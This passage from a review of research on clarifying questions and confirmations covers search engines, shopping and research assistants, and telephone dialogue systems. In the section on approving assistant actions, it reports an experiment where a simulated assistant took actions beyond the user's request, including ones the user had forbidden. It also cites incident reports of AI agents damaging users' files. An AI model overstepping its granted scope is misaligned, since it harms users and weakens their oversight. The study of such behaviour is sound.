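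Of those who answered questions, 61% preferred the version with images. Average satisfaction was 3.67 out of 5 with images and 3.70 without, and answering took 79 seconds with images and 76 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Answers to the text-only questions were slightly shorter but led to better search results, probably because someone who can see a picture may reply "the first one", which is clear to a person but gives a search engine no useful words. The answer "Yes, I do" in Qulac caused the same problem. Images did improve the search results when people rewrote a query.

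The study also gives a rough measure of the effort needed to answer a question and to rewrite a query, which the economic models of search leave open. Answering a question took an average of 78 seconds and rewriting a query took 135, about 1.7 times as long. In the earlier example of feedback after results, two rounds of questions were best under the formula when a new query took four times as much effort as an answer. At 1.7 times, it is best to ask none. Both times include reading a description of the task, which lowers the ratio. If the reading took 45 seconds, the ratio would be 2.8, still too low to justify a full round. Different people did the two tasks, so this is only a first estimate.

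The time per answer also varied greatly between experiments, so a designer can't use a single figure for how long a question takes. Choosing "yes" or "no" took about 7 seconds in the product study, while reading a task and typing a reply took more than ten times as long here.

### People who are free to leave

The participants in these experiments spent time and effort on questions, and some became irritated or stopped answering, though they were still taking part. None of these studies measured how often a question makes people abandon a session, meaning that they leave before their need is met, when they are free to go elsewhere. Ma and colleagues removed incomplete conversations from their data, so anyone who quit would not appear in the results.

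Irritation is a poor measure of whether people will stop using a chatbot. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbot features that made people do more work at each turn of a writing task. Participants reported more mental effort and frustration than with ordinary ChatGPT, and some doubted that the help was worth the trouble. All of them finished the study, but they might have quit if they had been using the chatbot at home.

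The product study allows a rough estimate of how quickly people lose patience. If the chance of stopping because of fatigue or irrelevant questions was the same after each question, it was about 2% when the system used correct answers and 3% when it used people's own. Losing 2.2% of users would cancel GPT-5.2's gain from a second question in *Clarify-Then-Search*, and even paid participants gave up at about that rate. However, they still had sixteen products to look at when they stopped, and a well-chosen question might bother them less.

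Other recent studies come closer to ordinary use but don't isolate the effect of clarifying questions. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked people in New York and New Jersey to choose a live event, with a chance of winning real tickets to it. People who could search only by chatting took 26% longer than those who had filters, or both filters and an AI search box, and were less satisfied. They put so much effort into writing requests that they often picked one of the first suggestions. So when a conversation takes a lot of effort, people may settle for a worse choice instead of leaving. Questions could do similar harm unnoticed if people trust the results more after answering and check them less. A study cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that questions can raise trust and confidence while demanding more mental effort.

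*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) examines 250,000 real conversations and includes abandoning a topic among the ways people respond to difficulties. It counts people as abandoning a topic when they move on to an unrelated request, whatever the difficulty was. It can't count someone who closes the window after an annoying question, because that person sends no further message to classify.

A live service could measure abandonment directly by showing a clarifying question to a random half of the people who make similar requests, then comparing how many in each half leave without what they came for. It would have to count everyone who saw the question, not just those who answered it. It would also need far more people than any experiment in this section. If 20% of people leave even when they aren't shown a question, the test would need about 5,500 people in each half to have an 80% chance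 of detecting a rise of 2.2 percentage points.

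## Whether people check results less after answering questions

A person who answers a clarifying question may feel that the assistant has understood her, and so may read its results less carefully and miss a mistake. Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Is That Clear?* by planting mistakes in an assistant's recommendations.

### Plans with a planted error

In the experiment, half of the 180 participants answered two clarifying questions before seeing each of the assistant's plans, and the other half received the plans straight away. Each participant judged three plans, drawn from six situations such as buying earbuds, renting a flat and fitting a smart lock.

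Each situation had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with a preference that the person had not yet expressed. For the smart lock, the requirements were a lock with a keypad, installation within a week, and access for a neighbour looking after a cat on all eleven days from the 12th to the 22nd.

The assistant asked about two of the three parts. It asked, for example, whether the person would rather fit the lock herself or pay someone to do it. If she chose to fit it herself, the correct plan was for her to do so, and she could finish within five days. In the faulty plan, she would also fit it herself, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. This plan matched the preference she had just given but broke the one-week limit. In the part about access, the planted error was a seven-day schedule, which would have locked the neighbour out for the last four visits.

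Each person saw one correct plan and two plans with one error each. For people who had answered questions, one error was in a part the questions had covered, and the other was in the part the assistant had not asked about. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the plan, so anyone could find the error by comparing the two. People either accepted the plan or marked the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request. Zheng and colleagues chose errors that broke a requirement after a pilot with 21 people, in which six noticed a broken requirement and only one noticed a fact that contradicted the assistant's sources.

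### More acceptance of good and bad plans

| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a plan | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Average time deciding what to change | 81.0 seconds | 60.4 seconds |
| All plans accepted unchanged | 46% | 60% |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty plans in which the person named the error | 38% | 30% |
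| Plans for which the person opened a source | 46% | 37% |

The differences in naming errors, opening sources, and people's ratings of their general trust in the assistant were not statistically significant.

Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct plans and 13 for faulty ones. People who had answered questions could therefore tell good plans from bad about as well as those who had not, but were more likely to accept both. The harm this does depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes. In the experiment, two-thirds of the plans were faulty, so for every 100 plans, people accepted 5 more correct ones and about 9 more faulty ones. If only one plan in ten were faulty, they would accept 13.5 more correct plans and 1.3 more faulty ones. Asking questions would then be harmful on balance only if the harm from accepting a faulty plan were more than ten times the benefit of accepting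 a correct one.

People also had good reason to accept more plans, because the questions made the plans suit them better. Each preference had two options, and the software picked one at random if it had not asked about that preference. A plan would therefore match all three of a person's preferences one time in eight without questions, and half the time after two. Requests based on preference fell from 19% of plans to 11%.

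This better fit may also explain some of the extra acceptance of faulty plans. Someone who wanted a professional installer might have sent back a do-it-yourself plan without noticing the late bracket, but she no longer had that reason once the plan matched her preference. The share of people who kept the faulty paragraph itself rose from 57% to 66%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence that questions make people miss errors overall is therefore weaker than the evidence that they shorten the review.

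The effect is clearer in the results for where the error was.

| Faulty plans | No questions | Error in the part not asked about | Error in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan accepted unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Faulty paragraph kept | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Error named | 38% | 37% | 23% |

When the error was in a part the assistant had not asked about, people did almost as well as those who had answered no questions, even though they spent less time on the plan. Nearly all of the extra acceptance involved errors in parts the assistant had asked about. The difference between the two kinds of part was statistically significant on all three measures. Differences in error difficulty can't explain this, because each of the 18 planted errors appeared equally often in both kinds of part.

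At the end, the researchers explained each error and asked people whether they had noticed it. People who had not answered clarifying questions said yes for 50% of faulty plans, compared with 40% for those who had, again not a significant difference. In 24% of the cases where people said yes, they had still kept the faulty paragraph. Some may have thought the error too minor to mention, and others may have falsely remembered noticing it after reading the explanation.

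### Feeling understood

Zheng and colleagues explain these results with an idea from research on human conversation. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, point out that communicating requires both saying something and getting evidence that the listener has understood it. In one of their examples, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". Only her answer shows him that she has understood the question. Clark and Brennan call this process grounding, and it continues until both people believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. People also try to keep their joint effort low, so they have little reason to keep checking after that point.

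An exchange about fitting a lock follows the same pattern. The assistant asks who will fit it, the user says she will, and the assistant gives her a plan for fitting it herself. She has good evidence that the assistant registered her choice, but none that it checked when the bracket would arrive. Similarly, Barbara could understand Alan's question perfectly and still answer it wrongly. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treat what they have discussed as settled and see less need to check it.

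The ratings fit this explanation. On a seven-point scale, people who had answered questions gave the assistant 5.4 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 from the others. They also felt less need to double-check its plans (5.1 compared with 5.7). But people gave these ratings after judging all three plans, so the ratings can't show that feeling understood caused the shorter reviews.

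General trust did not differ significantly between the groups, but 81% of people who had answered questions agreed that being asked made them trust the final response more. The comparison between groups is the better evidence because it doesn't rely on people guessing how they would have felt without the questions. People may still have trusted a particular plan more while their opinion of the assistant stayed the same.

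Personalisation could produce the same pattern without any feeling of being understood. Users may read a paragraph less closely when it follows their own choice, because it looks right, than when it follows a random one. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who answered questions also received a plan that used the answers. Researchers could separate them by collecting everyone's preferences a week earlier and giving both groups plans that fit equally well, but asking only one group questions in the conversation.

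Fatigue is a less convincing explanation. People who answered questions did extra work before each plan, but they found judging the plans no more demanding than people who weren't asked any, and most didn't consider the questions much effort. Tiredness should also have made them miss errors everywhere, not mainly in the parts they had discussed. Because they were paid a flat fee, they may have had a fixed amount of time in mind and used some of it on the questions, but the same objection applies. Familiarity with the options may have helped them read faster, but it doesn't explain why they kept a bracket that would arrive too late.

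None of the participants had to pay for the lock or live with it. Someone spending her own money might check more carefully, but she would be less likely to have a tidy list of her requirements beside the plan.

### Habituation to warnings

Each person in this experiment answered only six questions. A person who uses an assistant every day could face hundreds of questions and confirmations, and may stop paying attention to them. Psychologists use the term "habituation" for a response that weakens with repetition, and security researchers have studied it in detail because people so often click through warnings.

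In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) ran a three-week field experiment with 102 students on their own Android phones. Each weekday, the students installed and ranked three apps from a special app store. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers told the students not to install any app that requested permission to charge a credit card, delete photos, record from the microphone at any time or sell browsing data, and the students had to pass a quiz on these rules.

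The students saw an average of 4.7 warnings a day, about a third of them for risky apps. At the start, they refused 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, students whose warnings always looked the same refused only 55%. Another group, whose warnings changed in appearance, for example in colour or animation, still refused 76%.

The students knew which permissions to refuse, so confusion about the rules did not cause the decline. They may have learned that ignoring a warning did no harm, since all the apps were safe. But both groups had the same chance to learn this, and the group with changing warnings remained more careful, so fading attention probably explains part of the decline. In a companion experiment, 15 people viewed warnings and other software images in a brain scanner on five consecutive days. Their eyes settled on an average of 9.1 points per image on the first day and 7.35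 on the last, with a partial recovery overnight.

Habituation can also spread to a warning that someone has never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings* (2019), Vance, Eargle and colleagues had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into photographs and drawings. After each picture, they saw a notice with their score and had to click "continue". Some people saw a security warning after the first picture, while others saw it only after 14 notices.

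When the warning was a location request that looked much like the score notice, agreement rose from about 25% to 46% after the 14 notices, making the odds of agreeing 2.6 times as high. There was no significant change for two warnings that looked different from the notice. People who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning responded no faster after 14 notices than after none, so general tiredness or haste is an unlikely cause of the increase.

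A much larger experiment on a live service also found that a prompt's appearance affected how people responded. In *Trained to accept?*, Böhme and Köpsell (2010) showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent request. People were more likely to accept blindly when the request resembled a software licence agreement. They were less likely to agree when polite wording and buttons stressed that the choice was voluntary.

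### Approving what an assistant does

Confirmations from an AI assistant are closer to search than security warnings are, because they concern a task the user requested. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

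One group reviewed every action, and approved 40% of the seven extra ones. Another group first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked them about an extra action, they approved it 67% of the time.

Simple fatigue doesn't explain this difference, since people who had written rules answered an average of only 10.9 prompts, against 18 in the other group. Selection explains some of it, because anyone who had chosen "never" for an action did not get a prompt about it. But even with the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically included, 60% of the extra actions went ahead in the rule-writing group. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, much as answering a question seems to do. Yan did not test this, and the two groups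 differed in other ways.

Some of the approvals were probably sensible. Nearly everyone let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which was not part of the task, though a traveller might welcome it. But in 56 cases, the assistant asked about an extra action that the person had said beforehand it should never take, and in 24 of them the person approved it. Ratings of control were high in both groups and did not differ reliably, so feeling in control is a poor guide to how much control a person has.

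With longer use, some people stop reviewing actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving AI agents and their users' files. In 80 of them, automatic approval was on, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. These reports can't show how common automatic approval is among people whose agents cause no trouble. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that people may repeatedly approve actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working, and that such approvals are weak evidence of what they wanted.

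### How far this applies to confirmations in search

None of these experiments had people approve restated search goals over several weeks, so the size of any decline in checking during search is unknown. A shopper has more reason to read "running headphones under $100" than a warning about an app's permissions, because it describes what she is trying to buy. She may also notice a mistake within seconds because the prices on the screen are too high, whereas the students who installed risky apps never saw any harm.

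A restated goal also changes from one search to the next, but this may not be enough to keep people reading it. The permissions in the students' warnings changed with each app, and refusals still fell when the warning box always looked the same. The Batman experiment also suggests that if an assistant uses one style of panel for everything, a shopper who has dismissed a dozen trivial messages might approve a change of budget without reading it.

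Approving a restated goal without reading it can also be reasonable. Suppose one restated goal in twenty is wrong and approving a wrong one wastes a minute. Even if reading catches every mistake, it saves an average of only three seconds per confirmation, so a shopper who needs four seconds to read one is better off clicking "yes" every time. If the assistant restates the goal only when it has reason to doubt it, and one restatement in four is wrong, reading saves an average of 15 seconds.

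## Observation of search engines and assistants in use

Companies that run search engines and assistants can observe people who are doing their own searches and are free to ignore clarifying questions. Microsoft published the most detailed evidence of this kind in 2020, from the clarification pane in Bing.

### Who clicked on Bing's questions

The MIMICS datasets come from this pane, which showed a question and a few clickable answers above the results. Clicking an answer started a new search. Bing didn't show the pane for navigational queries, in which a person is looking for a particular site.

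In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) studied 74.6 million displays of the clarification pane for 5.5 million different queries. They measured engagement as the rate at which people clicked on the pane, and reported it only relative to the average, which they set to 1.

| Kind of query | Relative engagement |
|---|---|
| Natural-language questions | 1.58 |
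| Other queries | 0.96 |
| Faceted | 1.52 |
| Ambiguous | 0.70 |
| Most frequent third of searches | 0.99 |
| Middle third | 1.02 |
| Rarest third | 1.01 |

People who typed a full question were about 1.6 times as likely to click as others. Engagement also rose with query length, even though longer queries may say more about what the person wants. Search engines often handle long queries less well, so the results may have left more people looking for help.

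Engagement varied widely with the wording of the question. "What would you like to know about ...?" suits almost any query and was the most common wording, but it drew relatively few clicks. More specific questions, such as "Who are you shopping for?", drew many more. The largest gap was between "Which ... do you mean?" and "What are you trying to do?". Zamani and colleagues reported a 500% difference, which could mean that the second wording had either five or six times the engagement of the first. Bing used these wordings with different queries, which may explain some of the gap.

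Engagement varied little with the number of answers in a pane. Relative engagement was 0.95 for panes with two answers and between 1.03 and 1.05 for those with three to five. By contrast, annotators who judged the quality of panes for MIMICS-Duo clearly preferred those with more answers.

In 7.3% of interactions with the pane, people clicked on more than one answer. Zamani and colleagues suggest that many of them wanted to explore. Some may have been disappointed by the first answer, although trained annotators rated 89% of the results pages that the answers led to as good. A click on a second answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean the person changed goals.

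### How the layout affected clicks

Bing arranged the answers from left to right, roughly in order of popularity and relevance. The first answer would therefore attract more clicks even if its position had no effect. To separate the effect of position from that of popularity, Zamani and colleagues found 46,573 queries for which Bing had shown panes that differed only in the order of two neighbouring answers.

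If position didn't matter, an answer would have a higher click rate on the left in about half of the comparisons. It did in 56% of comparisons with two answers and in 56% to 58% with three. The first two positions were an exception when there were more answers, as moving an answer from second place to first raised its click rate in only 47% of comparisons with four answers and 48.5% with five. These percentages measure how often an answer did better on the left, not how many extra clicks it received.

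Button size, which increased with the length of the answer, also affected clicks. In a statistical model of the clicks, a larger button took clicks from its neighbour, and answers further to the right received fewer. The effect of size was strongest when there were few answers, while position mattered more when there were many. Zamani and colleagues use size to explain the exceptions in first place, but a button keeps its size when it moves, so size could explain them only if its effect depended on position.

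When users had two answers to choose from, a model that accounted for the answers' position and size had less than half the prediction error of a model that assumed no bias. With five answers, the two models had nearly the same error. A shopper's click on "travel" is therefore weaker evidence of what she wants if that button was the largest or furthest to the left, particularly when she had only two choices.

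### Whether the questions helped

A person may be satisfied without clicking a result, for instance because a box at the top of the page answers her question. Zamani and colleagues therefore looked for two signs of dissatisfaction, returning quickly from a result and entering a similar query within a short time, such as five minutes. Dissatisfaction was 16.6% lower in sessions where people used the pane than in Bing overall.

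They caution that this comparison is not fully representative, because Bing didn't show the pane for many of the queries in the overall figure. People also chose whether to use the pane. In the university web-search experiment described earlier, people who clicked on questions seemed to differ from those who ignored them in skill or in the difficulty of their searches, and the same could be true on Bing.

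The measure may also favour the pane. Without the pane, someone who searches for "headphones" and then types "headphones for running" looks dissatisfied, because she has entered a similar query soon after the first. With it, she can click "running" instead. If Bing doesn't count that click as a new query, measured dissatisfaction falls even though her first results were no better. Zamani and colleagues note that a randomised test of the pane is difficult because a click creates a new query and results page, and they leave a full study of satisfaction to future work.

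*Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval* (Zamani, Dumais and colleagues, 2020) reports a separate, randomised-style test on Bing of two versions of the pane, each shown to 2.5 million users in the United States for a week. One version had a clarifying question above a set of answers, and the other replaced the question with the fixed title "select one to refine your search". The design, position and search results were the same. Clickthrough was 48.6% higher with the question.

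This is good evidence that the wording above the answers affects clicks. Because everyone in the test saw a pane, it can't show whether either version was better than no pane. It also can't show whether the extra clicks helped people find what they wanted. The published results don't give the original click rate, so the 48.6% rise could be from 2% to about 3% or from 20% to about 30%. People may also have noticed the question more because it was new. Nearly all the panes in the MIMICS-Click collection have the fixed title, which got fewer clicks in this test.

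Zamani and colleagues also interviewed 24 people who had used a search engine with the pane for their everyday searches over two weeks. They rated the pane 9.14 out of 10. They said it made them more confident that the search engine understood them, and that questions about product features made shopping less stressful because they worried less about forgetting something. That confidence may not always be justified, since people in the experiment with planted errors checked plans less carefully after answering questions.

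In a smaller study, five people said that irrelevant questions didn't spoil their searches. Later experiments with students and paid participants found that a poor question made people less satisfied and less likely to use the next one. The findings may differ because the smaller study had few interviews, or because people could still see good results below Bing's pane.

### Why people ignored questions about ambiguous queries

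The Bing results seem to contradict those from Qulac. When Aliannejadi and colleagues chose the best possible question for each need, ambiguous queries gained more than faceted ones. On Bing, people were less than half as likely to engage with the pane after an ambiguous query as after a faceted one.

Zamani and colleagues suggest that one meaning of an ambiguous query is often much more common than the others, and that the top results already serve it, so most people can skip the question. There is some support for this explanation, because the first answer's lead over the second in clicks was much larger for ambiguous queries. Across all queries, engagement was also higher when past users had clicked on a wider range of results, which suggests that people use the pane more when no single page suits most of them.

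People don't always ignore the pane when one meaning is much more common, though. When Bing asked which version of Windows people wanted, "Windows 10" received more than ten times as many clicks as the other versions, yet engagement with the pane was high. Zamani and colleagues think that people assume their meaning is obvious and notice the ambiguity only after searching. Their explanation for ambiguous queries therefore depends on the results already being right for most people.

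The two findings can both be true because Qulac gives every need equal weight, however rare, while Bing's clicks reflect how many people have each need. Suppose an ambiguous query and a faceted query each have two possible needs, and the top results serve only the first. Suppose also that a question is worth 0.8 to someone who wants the other meaning of the ambiguous query, but 0.6 to someone who wants the other facet, because the existing results are still of some use to her.

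| | Ambiguous query | Faceted query |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain if both needs count equally | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Share of real users with the second need | 10% | 50% |
| Average gain per real user | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The values are invented, but they show how the order can reverse even when the question stays equally useful to the people who need it.

The results may also conflict because of how the researchers classified queries. The TREC organisers labelled the queries in Qulac themselves, whereas software classified the Bing queries as ambiguous or not based on the question and answers in each pane. "Which ... do you mean?" is a natural question for an ambiguous query, and it had by far the lower engagement in the comparison of wordings above. The low figure for ambiguous queries may therefore partly reflect an unappealing question.

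Bing could test the wording by showing random groups of users different questions with the same answers. To test the main explanation, it could ask a random sample of users which meaning they wanted. If the explanation is right, those who wanted a less common meaning should use the pane much more often than those who wanted the usual one. Bing could also move results for the usual meaning lower on the page in a small random share of searches and see whether more users click on the pane, although this would make those searches worse for most users.

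Even if few people engage with the question, it could still help the one in ten who doesn't find what they need in the results. The other nine can easily ignore a pane on a results page, but if an assistant stops and waits for an answer, all ten have to respond.

### Research modes in 2026

Several assistants now have a research mode, in which they spend minutes searching and reading before they write a report. A wrong guess about what the user wants wastes more time in this mode than in an ordinary search, so the assistant has more reason to check the request first.

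According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions before it starts its research. It also shows a research plan that users can edit, and they can interrupt the research later to change its focus. Microsoft tells users that its Researcher agent may also ask clarifying questions, and encourages them to take part.

Google has used two designs for confirming a user's intent. *Use Deep Search in AI Mode for in-depth research* describes a version of Deep Search, built on the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, that asks the user questions. She can press "Start" with or without replying. In *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the system instead writes a plan, and the user can choose "Edit plan" or "Start research".

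Two of Gemini Deep Research's developers, Aarush Selvan and Mukund Sridhar, explained in Latent Space's podcast interview *The Inventors of Deep Research* (February 2025) why the product shows users a plan. A request such as "tell me about batteries" could be about new inventions or a particular battery chemistry. People often don't know enough about a subject to say which aspects interest them, so the developers decided to show them some possibilities instead of only asking. Sridhar and Selvan (2025) add in *How Deep Research Works* that the plan signals that the user has started a slower kind of task than an ordinary chat.

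In early tests, nobody edited the research plan. People could already change it by typing, but the developers added a button to draw attention to the option. They told Latent Space that most people still pressed start without editing, but gave no percentage. Some may have read the plan and agreed with it, and others may not have read it. The developers still valued the plan as a way to show people why they would get a particular report.

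Not every research mode begins with a check. Anthropic tells users that Claude starts its research when they ask a question.

### Shopping assistants in 2026

At its launch in November 2025, OpenAI's shopping research tool asked about the buyer's budget, who the product was for and which features mattered. The user could then mark products "Not interested" or "More like this" while the search continued, according to OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025).

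By October 2026, OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* put more emphasis on inferring what the shopper wants from her request, saved memories and instructions. In its example, ChatGPT may leave out clown costumes for a dog because the owner has said she dislikes clowns, even though she might have been open to one. She can ask for a correction if something looks wrong, but she may not realise that a product is missing.

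Grocery services often fill a basket first and let the customer change it. *Uber Eats rolls out AI assistant for grocery shopping* (Axios, 2026) describes an assistant that uses past orders to turn a typed list or a photograph into a basket, then lets the customer change quantities or brands. Instacart's Clementine, launched in September 2026, can similarly list someone's usual purchases and takes account of saved preferences, such as nut-free food. Correcting a basket may be easier than answering a question about every item, if the customer checks the basket before paying.

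Amazon also relies on what it already knows about a customer. In May 2026, it renamed its shopping assistant from Rufus to Alexa for Shopping. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* describes a memory shared between its website, app and Echo devices. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that the company wants this to reduce repeated searches and questions. With a shared memory, a runner could avoid explaining her needs twice, but the assistant could also apply an old preference of hers when she is looking for a present.

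### Rates that companies do not publish

None of these companies' documents reports how often people answer a clarifying question, skip it or leave when they see one. They also don't report how often answers are wrong, or whether people who see a question get better results than people who don't. Microsoft's Bing studies are more informative, but they give only relative click rates and don't report how many people leave because of the pane.

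The figures that companies do release mostly measure use and spending. Axios reports that more than 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025. Engadget's *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine* reports that orders placed with the assistant typically exceed Instacart's average basket of $115. Customers may be finding more of what they need, or buying suggested items they would otherwise have left out. People planning a large shop may also be more likely to use the assistant.

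According to the software company Cosmic, Anthropic found that its coding assistant, Claude Code, asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%. These figures are for programming, and they don't show how many people answered the questions or whether the questions were useful.

Tests with simulated users give some evidence of what current models ask. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different kinds of people, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs on information tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model did so in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions asked by all models across the whole benchmark, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

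The simulated answers sometimes made the results worse. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant, and four simulated users chose 2025 or 2026, although the website had data for 2024. All four runs failed, while the original request succeeded without a question. Real users might have known the right year or checked it, so this test can't replace records of what people do.

Companies have enough users to collect those records. The randomised test of abandonment outlined earlier would need about 11,000 people, or roughly one in 27,000 of the customers who used Rufus in 2025.

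## Restating a goal for approval: evidence from dialogue systems

Gemini shows a research plan and waits for the user to confirm its working goal by pressing "Start research". A clarifying question would come earlier, while the system still had several candidate goals.

A system that assigns 95% probability to a goal gains only about 0.29 bits of information, on average, from asking the user to confirm it, and a plain "no" does not identify the right goal. Confirming mainly serves to catch an occasional mistake before it does harm.

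### Three ways to handle a missing budget

In the headphone session, the shopper asked for running headphones under $100, and six turns later the assistant was ranking $240 noise-cancelling models. Besides saying nothing, the assistant had three ways to handle the change in price.

| Form | What the assistant does | If the limit still holds, she must | If she has raised it, she must |
|---|---|---|---|
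| Explicit confirmation | Asks whether to look above $100, up to about $240, and waits | Say no | Say yes |
| Implicit confirmation | Mentions that it is now including pairs up to $240, and asks if she wants over-ear or in-ear | Object to the price, and perhaps answer the question as well | Answer the question |
| Acting with an easy undo | Shows the $240 pairs under the label "price limit removed", with a button to restore it | Notice the label and press the button | Do nothing |

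If the system acts without asking and offers an undo, shoppers who really have changed their minds have the least to do, and those who haven't can reverse the action with one tap. But shoppers have to notice the label, just as they have to notice the system's remark in implicit confirmation.

### How callers responded to wrong guesses

Most of the evidence on explicit and implicit confirmation comes from telephone systems of the 1990s and 2000s, which misrecognized callers' speech so often that they had to repeatedly confirm what callers had said. Speech recognition has improved greatly since then, so their error rates are out of date, but how people react when a machine gets their goal wrong has probably changed less.

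Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001), in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, studied 120 calls that 20 people made to two Dutch train-timetable systems. One system mostly used implicit confirmation and the other used only explicit confirmation. In one call, a man wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, but the system asked what day he wanted to travel from Eindhoven to Winsum.

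Wrong implicit confirmations are awkward to correct because the caller has to reject something the question takes for granted. Replies to them averaged 7.1 words, and only 15% contained "no" or an equivalent, compared with 3.4 words and 57% for wrong explicit confirmations. Callers reacted similarly whether the system had misheard them or had made a wrong assumption, such as that they wanted to travel today. This makes the results more relevant to a shopping assistant, which is more likely to assume a new budget than to mishear one.

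Krahmer and colleagues found that 92% of replies to wrong implicit confirmations included a correction, but there were only 29 such confirmations. They had also set aside 44 of their 487 exchanges, including those in which the caller accepted a wrong value, so the true correction rate was probably lower and the method probably less safe than it appears.

In *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, Bohus (2007) counted the mistakes that callers left uncorrected in 449 calls to RoomLine, a system for booking conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. RoomLine also repeated details in messages that were not designed to check them, such as an announcement that it had found three rooms on Monday between 2 and 4 p.m.

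| How RoomLine mentioned a wrong value | Cases | Not corrected in the caller's next turn |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 279 | 29 (10%) |
| Implicit confirmation | 229 | 118 (52%) |
| Incidental mention | 457 | 319 (70%) |

Callers did not correct most of the mistakes in the incidental mentions, which resemble the heading a shopping assistant puts above a list of products. The comparison is not a fair experiment, though, because RoomLine usually used explicit confirmation when its confidence in a value was lower, and it never used implicit confirmation for commands such as "help". These differences could explain part of the gap between 10% and 52%, but probably not all of it.

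Callers had good reasons to ignore some mistakes. If RoomLine wrongly noted that a caller wanted a whiteboard, the caller could still book a suitable room. Callers let 118 wrong implicit confirmations pass at first. They tried to correct 49 of these later in the call, and 47 of those 49 affected whether the booking would succeed. They never corrected another 14 that also affected the booking.

Suppose an assistant raises the price limit for 100 shoppers, 30 of whom still want to spend under $100. If they behaved like RoomLine's callers, about 3 of the 30 would not object at first to an explicit confirmation, compared with about 15 for an implicit one. About 9 of those 15 would never object, and for about 2 of them the mistake would spoil the result. Whether all 100 shoppers are worth questioning therefore depends on whether the designer wants to prevent 12 early mistakes or only the few that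 do lasting harm.

RoomLine's callers could also judge which mistakes mattered because they had a written task to complete. A shopper who hasn't noticed that the limit is gone can't judge whether the loss matters.

### What silence tells a system

RoomLine's original rules treated a lack of objection as approval. After an implicit confirmation, if the system detected neither a "no" nor a new value, it raised its confidence in the old value to 0.95. That was far too high, because callers often left mistakes uncorrected.

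The same rates show how much an assistant could learn from a shopper's reply. In the earlier example, there was a 60% chance that the shopper had changed her goal after she clicked on a $240 model. If she doesn't correct an implicit confirmation, the chance rises to about 74%. If she says "yes" to an explicit one, it rises to about 99%, because RoomLine's callers said "yes" to only 1% of wrong explicit confirmations.

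The 99% figure depends on people listening to the question, but participants in Yan's experiment approved 43% of the requests for actions they had earlier ruled out. If shoppers approved wrong restatements that often, a "yes" would raise the chance that the restatement is right only from 60% to about 77%, which would make it little better evidence than silence.

Bohus and Rudnicky (2005), in *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, replaced such rules with a trained model that used the caller's reply and other clues, such as the system's earlier confidence, to estimate the probability that a value was correct. They later found that they had used some of the test data when choosing these clues, but repeating the work correctly on several problems made little difference. Bohus's thesis reports how often the system was wrong about a value before and after each kind of check.

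| | Before the reply | After RoomLine's rules | After a simple rule with a perfect transcript | After the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit confirmation | 30.8% | 16.5% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Implicit confirmation | 30.3% | 26.1% | 18.3% | 14.0% |
| Incidental mention | 15.2% | 14.9% | 12.4% | 9.4% |

The simple rule kept the old value unless the caller objected or gave a new one. With a perfect transcript, it left few errors after explicit confirmations but many after implicit ones, because callers didn't always correct a wrong value. The trained model did better after implicit confirmations because it also used how plausible the value was and how easily the recogniser confused it with others. An assistant could similarly treat a jump from $100 to $240 as less plausible than a jump to $110, even if the shopper objects to neither.

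Krahmer and colleagues recommend starting with implicit confirmation and switching to explicit confirmation when the caller's replies suggest a problem. Their program used only whether the caller confirmed and how many details she corrected, and it correctly classified 96% of exchanges as containing a mistake or not. Always guessing that there was no mistake would have been right 68% of the time. But people had labelled these features by hand, and the researchers counted an exchange as having no mistake if the caller explicitly accepted one. The method therefore detects complaints better than it detects mistakes, and would not help a shopper who never objects.

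*Predicting and Adapting to Poor Speech Recognition in a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Pan, 2000) describes TOOT, a train-timetable system that made a similar switch automatically. During a call, TOOT predicted whether it was having trouble recognising the caller's speech and changed how it conducted the conversation accordingly.

### Weighing extra turns against mistakes

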